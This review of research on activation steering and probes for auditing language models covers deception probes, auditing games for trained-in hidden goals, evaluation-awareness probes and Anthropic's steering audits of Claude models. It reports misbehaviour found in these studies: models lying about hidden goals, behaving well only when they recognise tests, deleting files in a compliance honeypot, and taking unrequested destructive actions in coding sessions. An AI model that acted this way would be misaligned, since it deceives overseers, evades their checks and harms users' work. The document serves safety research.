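Steering can do more damage in other languages than a test in English shows, even when the intended effect is the same. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering with the mean difference raised the smaller model's score for the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, the same as in English. But relevance to the user's instruction fell by 0.61, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26.

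Prompting the model to express the concept lowered relevance by 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and barely lowered fluency. Over a wider set of side effects, measured in English, no edit to hidden states had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. That comparison gives eleven side effects equal weight, which may not match a developer's priorities.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined why safety edits can disturb language. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. For each of eight languages, they found the features that best predicted harmful replies and those that best predicted the prompt's language.

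Switching off five harm features on Hindi questions cut harmful replies from 27 to 8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 51 to 20 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 11 to 8 percent in Gemma-2-9B. With these features off, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept to Hindi. The harm and language features pointed in similar directions in Llama and Qwen (cosines of 0.52 and 0.54) but not in Gemma (0.04).

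The largest shift came when Upadhyaya and Sikdar gave the models Vietnamese questions, switched off features associated with harmless replies in Vietnamese, and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 0.613 in Qwen, 0.051 in Gemma and 0.004 in Llama. When they repeated the edit in Qwen with features nearly at right angles to the language features, the share changed by about 0.01. This version also reduced harmful replies less, from 19.6 to 17.2 percent, while the original edit reduced them to 15.6 percent.

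Some of the apparent safety gains may only reflect replies that the edit turned into nonsense, because the judge models were instructed to count incoherent replies as safe. After the switch to Chinese features, only 64 percent of Qwen's replies were highly fluent.

### Steering only when needed

Many side effects arise because the edit acts on every input, including those that don't need it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), adding a refusal vector made models refuse everything, so the method uses a second vector to represent a condition, such as a certain kind of request. It adds the refusal vector only if the similarity between the hidden state and the condition vector passes a threshold, and results depend heavily on that threshold. Other methods, which *GAPS* (2026) reviews, use a trained probe to trigger the edit or set its strength.

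Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects. Their standard procedure rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, edits to refusal and hallucination had stronger effects but often more than twice the side effects. When the goal was to suppress refusals, conditional steering preserved the stronger effect and kept side effects near the level seen with the filter.

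Conditional steering worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, and the edit ran when it should not have. Even with a condition, steering Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination made it more biased and partly removed its refusals. A trigger can also fail to fire, and Xun's missed all 2,400 answers that needed the edit.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a gate that weakens the edit on prompts that differ from a set of reference prompts, and switches the edit off for the most unusual ones. For the adversarial prompts in Goyal and Daumé's experiment, switching off the edit would return Llama-3.1-8B to its unsteered safety of 0.55. But the gate also relies on hidden states, and a disguised request may look too much like a harmless one to trigger the gate.

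Other methods limit how much the edit changes. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steers only a fixed share of tokens, chosen as the model writes. In a test on reducing toxic language, judges preferred the steered text to the unsteered model's for following instructions. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the natural variation in hidden states to estimate how disruptive each edit would be, then seeks the least disruptive one that still moves the hidden state far enough in the chosen direction. Even a small disturbance can matter if it makes the model comply with a borderline request it would otherwise have refused.

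A developer can also set a limit in advance on how much ability a model may lose, then check on new data whether an edit stays within it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models. For each edit, Raj considered only strengths at which a pessimistic estimate of the loss on three ability tests stayed within the limit, and chose the one with the largest effect. Raj then tested the edit at that strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 percent of the edits still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of 3 points and 76.8 percent with 5.

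Chance may explain some of the failures at the 1-point limit. If an edit turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right in a test of 1,500 questions, accuracy does not change, but the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change is still about 1 point below zero. Edits with larger effects on behaviour in the first test nearly always had larger effects in the second, but the effects did not always carry over to freely written replies. Some edits that stayed within the limit also damaged abilities outside the three protected tests.

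## Audits tested against known or labelled behaviour

An auditor who reports that a model has no hidden goal may have missed one. To measure how often an auditing method is right, researchers need reference answers to compare its findings against. They can train a hidden trait into a model and see whether the auditor finds it, or they can let a model respond to many prompts and label each response. Both kinds of reference answer can be wrong, because the trained model may lack the intended trait and the labels usually come from other AI models, which can mislabel responses.

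Most tests of this kind read hidden states without editing them. They still matter for causal probing, because if a probe detects the wrong thing, an edit based on it will change the wrong thing.

### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a widely used probe for deception from nearly the same honest and dishonest instructions that Zou and colleagues used. The probe is a logistic regression trained to distinguish responses under honest instructions from those under dishonest ones, using the hidden states at every response token except the last five (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026).

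*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the test used situations in which the model deceived without being told to, such as insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the resulting AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

To use a probe as an alarm, a developer also has to choose a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2 percent.

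Even this probe would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 replies the probe would flag 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. About one flag in 15 would be right.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims in the work of Gemini agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the cases with false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent with false alarms on 1 percent. The probe read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' records, so it can only detect deception that leaves some sign in the text.

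### Truth, obedience and personas

A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions may learn to recognise the instruction. To test for this, von Klinski and colleagues asked three models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes on the 8,916 responses.

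In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. A second test therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. In a further test, the wrong answer followed an instruction and the right one did not. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of five probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

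| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
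| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always scored wrong answers that followed the instructions as more truthful than correct ones. Subtracting that probe's direction to make a model more honest might instead change how strictly it follows instructions.

The probe in the last row, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, passes the obedience test because its training data separate truth from obedience. Its result when both answers follow the same character prompt is better evidence, since it had not trained on such characters. But passing the tests for known confounds does not rule out others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two others almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

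Small differences in how a probe is fitted can greatly change its results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples in which the model answered as instructed. On the same set of trials where the truth conflicted with the instructed answer, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Lies that come from training

Auditors worry most about a model that conceals a goal it acquired in training. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), includes lies that come from training as well as prompted lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings, as did a classifier that uses a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

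These failures are hard to interpret because a model that makes false statements is not lying if it believes them or if it has merely learned to recite them. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They then trained 13 models whose beliefs they could check in the written reasoning. One had learned that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that it should use the feminine form, "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny knowing it, and then did so.

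The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the classifier fell to about 0.5, and a probe trained on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell to 0.65. Using another model to read the written reasoning gave 0.82, but this method had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

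Larger probes did much better a few months later. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In most of these, the context shows whether the last statement is false. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the final exchange. They tested it on two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguishes the lies from the true denials, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the true denials.

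So the information was available in the hidden states, and the low scores Cooney and colleagues found came from the probes they used. It is less certain that the probe detects lying, because it may instead be detecting that a goal the model was trained on is more familiar to it. Hollinsworth and colleagues often score the difference between a "yes" and a "no" to the same question, which would cancel any signal that is the same for both answers. A probe like this also has no single direction that a researcher could add or remove, so even an accurate one does not directly provide a way to edit the model.

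### Models trained to justify their behaviour

Some harmful models may not lie. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only this answer. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Its training rewarded answers that fit the justification. The Liar was hostile in 97.4 percent of replies to such questions and the Fanatic in 94.9 percent.

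Haralambiev built a probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

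The main finding is that the Fanatic looks much like the original model. But the probe also flagged the harmless original between a third and five sixths of the time, so it would be a poor detector even without a Fanatic.

A second probe read the hidden state between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one of similar meaning, the probe flagged every case. This weakens the explanation that the probe misses the Fanatic because the Fanatic believes its hostility is helpful, since such a belief should not depend so much on the wording. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05 on a scale where honest examples average 1, which suggests that the probe was reading states far outside its calibration range.

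The paper proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the harmful behaviour's trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random numbers. The proof assumes that hidden states reveal no more than the input. But a model that acts on such a trigger has to compute it, so its last hidden state must differ between a hostile and a helpful answer. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, is also easy to recognise. The experiment is therefore a useful counterexample from a simple task in small models (Haralambiev repeated it in Gemma 3 4B), but it does not establish a general limit.

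### Test awareness or prompt format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests, so auditors want to detect it. Researchers have usually trained probes for it on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that varied purpose and format separately. She had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark as informal test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

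| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the benchmark layout. Rewriting chats in an academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect on the probe. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this result as one reason it controls for surface cues.

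The second probe does much better, but Devbunova tested it on prompts from the same four collections used to train it. The opening line of a dialogue gives little evidence of whether anyone is testing the model, so a score of 100 percent may mean that the probe recognises the collection the line came from. Prompts from a new source would be a fairer test. The study covers only one model and only linear probes, and Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

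### Audits for hidden objectives

In an auditing game, someone trains a hidden objective into a model and auditors try to discover it. In the best-known game, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the objective was to please the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The tools included sparse autoencoders, but with only four teams and several tools, it is hard to tell how much any one tool helped. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

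Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it used only ordinary chat.

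The most useful additions did not involve the model's internals. In one, a second AI model wrote many document openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or edit hidden states helped mainly with models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. For those models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by about 4 points.

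Sometimes an internal tool made a large difference. The agent found opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that only generate prompts, the agent found this opposition in 15 runs. Agents also failed to use good clues. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles instead of looking for cheating.

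Ordinary questioning works less well when a model's explanations are false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. One rule might allow a safety violation only when oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and others confidently described a different rule. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

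When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were absent or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values, not which facts the decision depended on.

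All these audits look for traits that researchers deliberately trained into the models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show a trait equally strongly but acquired it through different training. It finds that the success of one internal tool, a model trained to describe hidden states in words, varies substantially among these models. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a harmful goal might arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted traits would help with natural ones.

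### Eleven checks for a safety probe

Audits can also be tested against labels for what a model does, which avoids planting traits. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to examine when a probe score is evidence about a model's behaviour. In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored the request 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses scored it 0.069. Both scores are right, but only the second is about what the model did. An auditor who treated the first as a measure of unsafe behaviour would count a correct refusal as a failure.

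Li and colleagues wrote eleven checks and applied them to probes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The first eight concern prediction.

| What the check covers | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples express the intended property | Partial |
| Layer | Chosen from the middle or later layers, with nearby layers reported | Pass |
| Shortcuts | AUROC falls by less than 15 points on paraphrased prompts | Pass |
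| New kinds of harm | AUROC of at least 0.75 on categories not used in training | Pass |
| Length | AUROC changes by at most 5 points when texts have matched lengths | Partial |
| Natural conversations | AUROC of at least 0.70 | Partial |
| Input alone | At least 10 points better than a classifier that uses only the input's word vectors | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC returns to 0.5, give or take 0.05, after training on random labels | Pass |
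| Deliberate changes to activations | No pass mark | Reported only |
| Agreement between causal methods | Three methods rank their effects on prompts similarly | Fail in all four models |
| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities nearly intact | Pass in Llama, fail in Qwen3, not tested in the others |

Passing a check is evidence only about what the check tested. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC by just 0.7 points, but the paraphrases kept item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could have relied on those numbers and still passed. The failure in Qwen3 is also weak evidence, because the model went from 25 to 22 correct answers on 100 maths problems, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

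The choice of comparison mattered as much as the checks. On prompts that sounded like a test, the probes' average AUROC was about 0.4 higher than that of a simple search for refusal phrases. The probes were better than a group of AI safety judges at recognising harmful requests (0.98 against 0.90) but no better at predicting unsafe behaviour (0.83 against 0.84). In a scenario that varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone scored 0.995 in Llama, against 0.728 for the probe.

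The probes' scores did not withstand deliberate changes to the activations.

### Predicting whether a response will be unsafe

Li and colleagues later ran a separate study with new probes. They made the item numbers identical and kept all copies of a request together in either the training or the test data. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it predicted the response before the model wrote any of it.

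| Model | AUROC for unsafe responses | Among harmful requests only | Unsafe responses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.973 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.938 | 0.898 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.899 | 0.810 | 174 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.889 | 0.850 | 42 |

The column for harmful requests is the most informative, because a probe that only detected harmfulness would have little basis for ranking one harmful request above another. In Llama, the new probe usually distinguished the harmful requests the model would answer from those it would refuse. This is strong evidence that a probe can predict behaviour on requests like these. But the new probes have not gone through all eleven checks, so most of the verdicts in the previous table are for different probes from the one with the best result.

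The response labels also came from AI judges. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labelled it unsafe, and no independent human labels confirm these verdicts. If the judges make the same mistakes, a probe can score well by predicting those mistakes. In an earlier scenario about sycophancy, three judges agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.44 (1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two large general models mostly agreed with each other but not with a model built to detect unsafe content. The general models and the specialised one may have applied different standards, and agreement alone can't show which standard was right.

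### Three causal methods that disagree

These predictions do not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To support a causal claim, Li and colleagues required three methods to agree on which prompts an intervention affects most.

- Steering adds the direction of a logistic regression probe to the hidden state.
- Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if activations from one run replaced those from another.
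- One-dimensional distributed alignment search learns a single direction along which swapping values between runs has the intended effect on the output.

They ranked the prompts by the size of each method's effect and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If steering ranks three prompts A, B, C and patching ranks them C, A, B, the correlation is −0.5. Each pair of methods had to reach at least 0.6.

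All four models failed. Attribution patching's rankings were essentially unrelated to those of the other two methods, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.05. Steering and alignment search agreed better, with correlations from 0.44 in Qwen3 to 0.80 in Llama, but both work with a single linear direction and may share the same errors.

The disagreement isn't evidence that the probes' directions have no causal role. Nobody has calibrated the threshold of 0.6, and the three methods also failed the agreement test in a control where interventions clearly worked. In that control, Li and colleagues changed refusal rates on held-out prompts by 70.8 percentage points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma.

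Disagreement between methods is still a problem for an auditor who wants to explain individual decisions. If a direction mattered greatly for a particular refusal according to one method but hardly at all according to another, the auditor needs an independent reason to prefer one of them.

### What an edit adds to a reading

An accurate probe is enough for predicting which requests need a human check. The Llama probe would be useful for this even if the model never used the direction the probe reads, provided that future requests resemble the tested ones. But the probe's accuracy would not support the claim that Llama refused the request about domestic violence because of that direction.

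Testing that claim would require an edit, with edits along random directions as a control. The probe's accuracy can't replace this test, since *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also finds that being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it.

An edit can also reveal behaviour that questioning the model can miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steers a model along the direction for a concept and measures how much its predictions change. This often showed substantial bias where changing the input text had shown little. A different way of changing the text, without steering, also revealed the bias, which makes the result much more convincing because the edit itself might have produced the bias.

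The steering tools in *AuditBench* show how steering can mislead an auditor without such a test. For each question, the auditing agent saw a normal answer and one from a steered model. Steering with a vector computed from prompts that tend to draw out confessions worked better than ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. But steering with a vector for honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognise the false confessions because they knew what they had trained into each model. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to check a confession by looking for the behaviour in unsteered answers.

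## How AI developers use probes and steering before and after release

A developer auditing a new model has no list of planted traits to check the findings against. Anthropic has used steering to audit several Claude models before release, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, mainly to estimate how they would behave if they did not recognise a test. Steering often made the models behave somewhat worse, which suggests that their good test results depended partly on recognising the tests. The steered tests don't give a reliable estimate of how often the same models misbehave in real use.

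### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A honeypot is a test scenario that gives a model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave. In one honeypot, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypot prompts. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of its answers it said it might be in a test.

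Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the model's hidden states on paired prompts. For example, one prompt might present a scenario as fictional and the other might present one as real. The researchers steered against each vector at every token and reran the honeypot tests.

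Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most led to misaligned actions on 0 to 5 percent of the prompts, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. Ten random features from the same autoencoder reduced the mentions less and caused no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 percent of the prompts without steering.

In the compliance scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, the model deleted the files. Anthropic regards this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But models that misbehave without steering usually reason aloud about what they are doing, and the steered model did not, so the edit may have impaired its reasoning instead.

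The effect varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes, the number stayed at zero. Anthropic also steered the model in automated audits, in which another AI model sets up scenarios and converses with it over many turns. In these audits, the steered model complied more with harmful instructions but did not begin to pursue harmful goals of its own. In one, it trained a content filter on user data marked "do not use", while stating that this violated the policy.

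An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same edits, and some of those edits made it misbehave on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour partly by making it more aware of tests and partly in other ways.

### What the controls rule out

The random features are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any push of this size makes the model misbehave. But ten random features are a small sample. If one in ten had such an effect, a sample of ten would include none of them about 35 percent of the time. The researchers also matched the size of the random features only to the other autoencoder features. The four vectors from paired prompts had different sizes, and one of them led the model to delete the files.

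The measured rates are also rough. A rate of 1 percent represents a single prompt, and the model answered each prompt only once per vector, always choosing the most probable next token. The highest of 14 such rates is likely to overstate the effect of the vector that produced it. Anthropic also chose the steering strengths "ad hoc", looking for the largest visible effect that did not significantly degrade the text. This is a sensible way to search for bad behaviour, but not to estimate how common it is.

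A vector may also combine test awareness with something else, such as caution, and the loss of caution alone could explain any increase in misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the paired prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour and the chosen features do not seem to encode ethics.

That answer is less convincing for "fake or suspicious content", one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in the audits. A model that is less alert to suspicious content may comply with a harmful request for reasons unrelated to testing, and it would still need that alertness after release. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the steered model behaves worse than the released one would, because steering removes a defence that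 would still work in real use.

Anthropic also checked whether the features were related to Sonnet 4.5's behaviour without any edits. The researchers ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and compared four features with its behaviour. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance, even when the researchers read the features only from the prompt, before the model had written anything. This result partly addresses whether findings from the steered model apply to the ordinary one. However, it is only a correlation, and Anthropic notes that the features explain a small part of the variation.

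### Later models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed types of training that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, then repeated the steering experiments with somewhat different vectors and tests. For Opus 4.6, it used only vectors from paired prompts. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used an automated pipeline to write the pairs and ran the experiments on an early version of the model.

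| Model | Vectors suppressed | Strength and place | Random control | Change in the automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Four prompt contrasts and several autoencoder features | 0.25 times the average length of a hidden state, in the middle layer | Random autoencoder features | Modest increase in misbehaviour; similar but weaker with random features |
| Opus 4.6 | Four prompt contrasts | 0.1 on a similar scale, in every layer | Unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving | Moderate increase with one vector |
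| Mythos Preview | Three prompt contrasts | 0.1, in every layer | Unrelated contrasts | Moderate increase with all three vectors |

In all three cases, the strength was roughly the highest that kept garbled or strange outputs rare. The later experiments edited every layer, and each addition carries over into the layers that follow, so an edit with strength 0.1 does not necessarily have a smaller effect than one with 0.25.

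The random controls mattered most for Opus 4.5. Steering with random features also made the model behave somewhat worse in the audits, so Anthropic attributes part of the increase in bad behaviour to steering itself. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users, suppressing some of the awareness vectors improved the model's behaviour, but random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. Without these controls, an auditor might have attributed changes of this size to evaluation awareness.

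Anthropic infers from the weaker effects that evaluation awareness is less important to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5, but acknowledges that the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. The effects could also be weaker because the new vectors were worse at capturing evaluation awareness. In the Opus 4.6 audits, all four vectors came from prompts meant to separate tests or fiction from real situations, but only the one contrasting testing with conversation had more than a small effect. An auditor who had tried only the other three might have concluded that evaluation awareness hardly mattered.

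For both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the increase came mainly from cooperation with users' harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly in Mythos Preview, and no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. In Opus 4.6, the rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero.

Anthropic often compares a steered new model with unsteered older ones. For example, steered Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. This suggests that models are getting safer, but it doesn't show that the new model is safe. Steering may also have left much of the new model's awareness of being tested in place, and the older model's score may depend on recognising tests.

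longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. According to the summary, Anthropic said the effect needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

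### How much awareness the edits removed

A model may still detect tests after it stops mentioning them. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 with an "activation oracle", a version of the model trained to describe hidden states in words. It steered the model during a blackmail scenario and had the oracle describe the hidden states at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each answer. Another Claude model then checked whether any description mentioned being in an evaluation.

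Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common despite a substantial drop. Checking for unspoken awareness serves much the same purpose as a completeness score, and the result suggests that the edit was far from complete.

The check could also overestimate how many answers were aware, because it classified an answer as aware if even one of 50 descriptions was positive. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 2 percent of tokens, about 64 percent of answers would count as aware even if the model had no awareness. Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview card that such descriptions can include invented details.

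A steered model's rate of misbehaviour may underestimate the rate in real use if the model still recognises the test. It may also overestimate that rate if the edit has damaged the model's reasoning or removed its ordinary wariness. Unless the auditor knows which error is larger, the steered rate can't serve as an upper or lower limit.

Anthropic looked for a different effect of evaluation awareness in a biology test, where a model might hide its abilities by answering badly on purpose. Suppressing the vectors for evaluation awareness or refusal did not significantly change the scores of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. This is some evidence that the models were not hiding knowledge and that the edits did not seriously damage it. But the score would also stay the same if an edit stopped a model from deliberately missing 5 percent of the questions and made it get a different 5 percent wrong.

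### A test with a known answer

An edit meant to reduce evaluation awareness is easier to judge on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and describes a similar project, in which Hua and his collaborators trained models to act differently during evaluations. Anthropic later took some of its paired prompts for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues on steering such models to act as if deployed.

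Suppose researchers train a model to misbehave in 40 percent of real tasks but never in tests. If suppressing its awareness of being tested raises the test rate to 38 percent, the edit has revealed nearly all of the misbehaviour, whereas a rise to only 8 percent would leave most of it hidden. Sonnet 4.5 has no known real-use rate for comparison, so its maximum of 8 to 9 percent could be far below or far above the true figure.

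As with other planted traits, steering that works on a model trained to have the trait might not work on an ordinary one. Training a model to behave differently in tests may create an unusually simple link between recognising a test and changing behaviour, which a single vector can break. In an ordinary model, several representations may each contribute a little to this behaviour. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness is complex in this way, which would help explain why its vectors had such different effects.

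### Looking for the causes of destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering on Mythos Preview to study destructive actions. Earlier versions of the model sometimes took such actions in coding sessions without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers found examples in the company's own use of the model, cut each transcript off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there under different steering edits.

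Steering towards positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors make the model act immediately, while the others make it stop and consider the risks.

The researchers then compared unsteered transcripts that led to a destructive action with similar ones in which the model stopped to think. Before a destructive action, the vectors for positive emotions were more active on average, and those for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active. This agreement with the steering results makes it more likely that steering revealed something about the unsteered model. It doesn't establish that the vectors represent emotions, since they could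 also differ in urgency or writing style.

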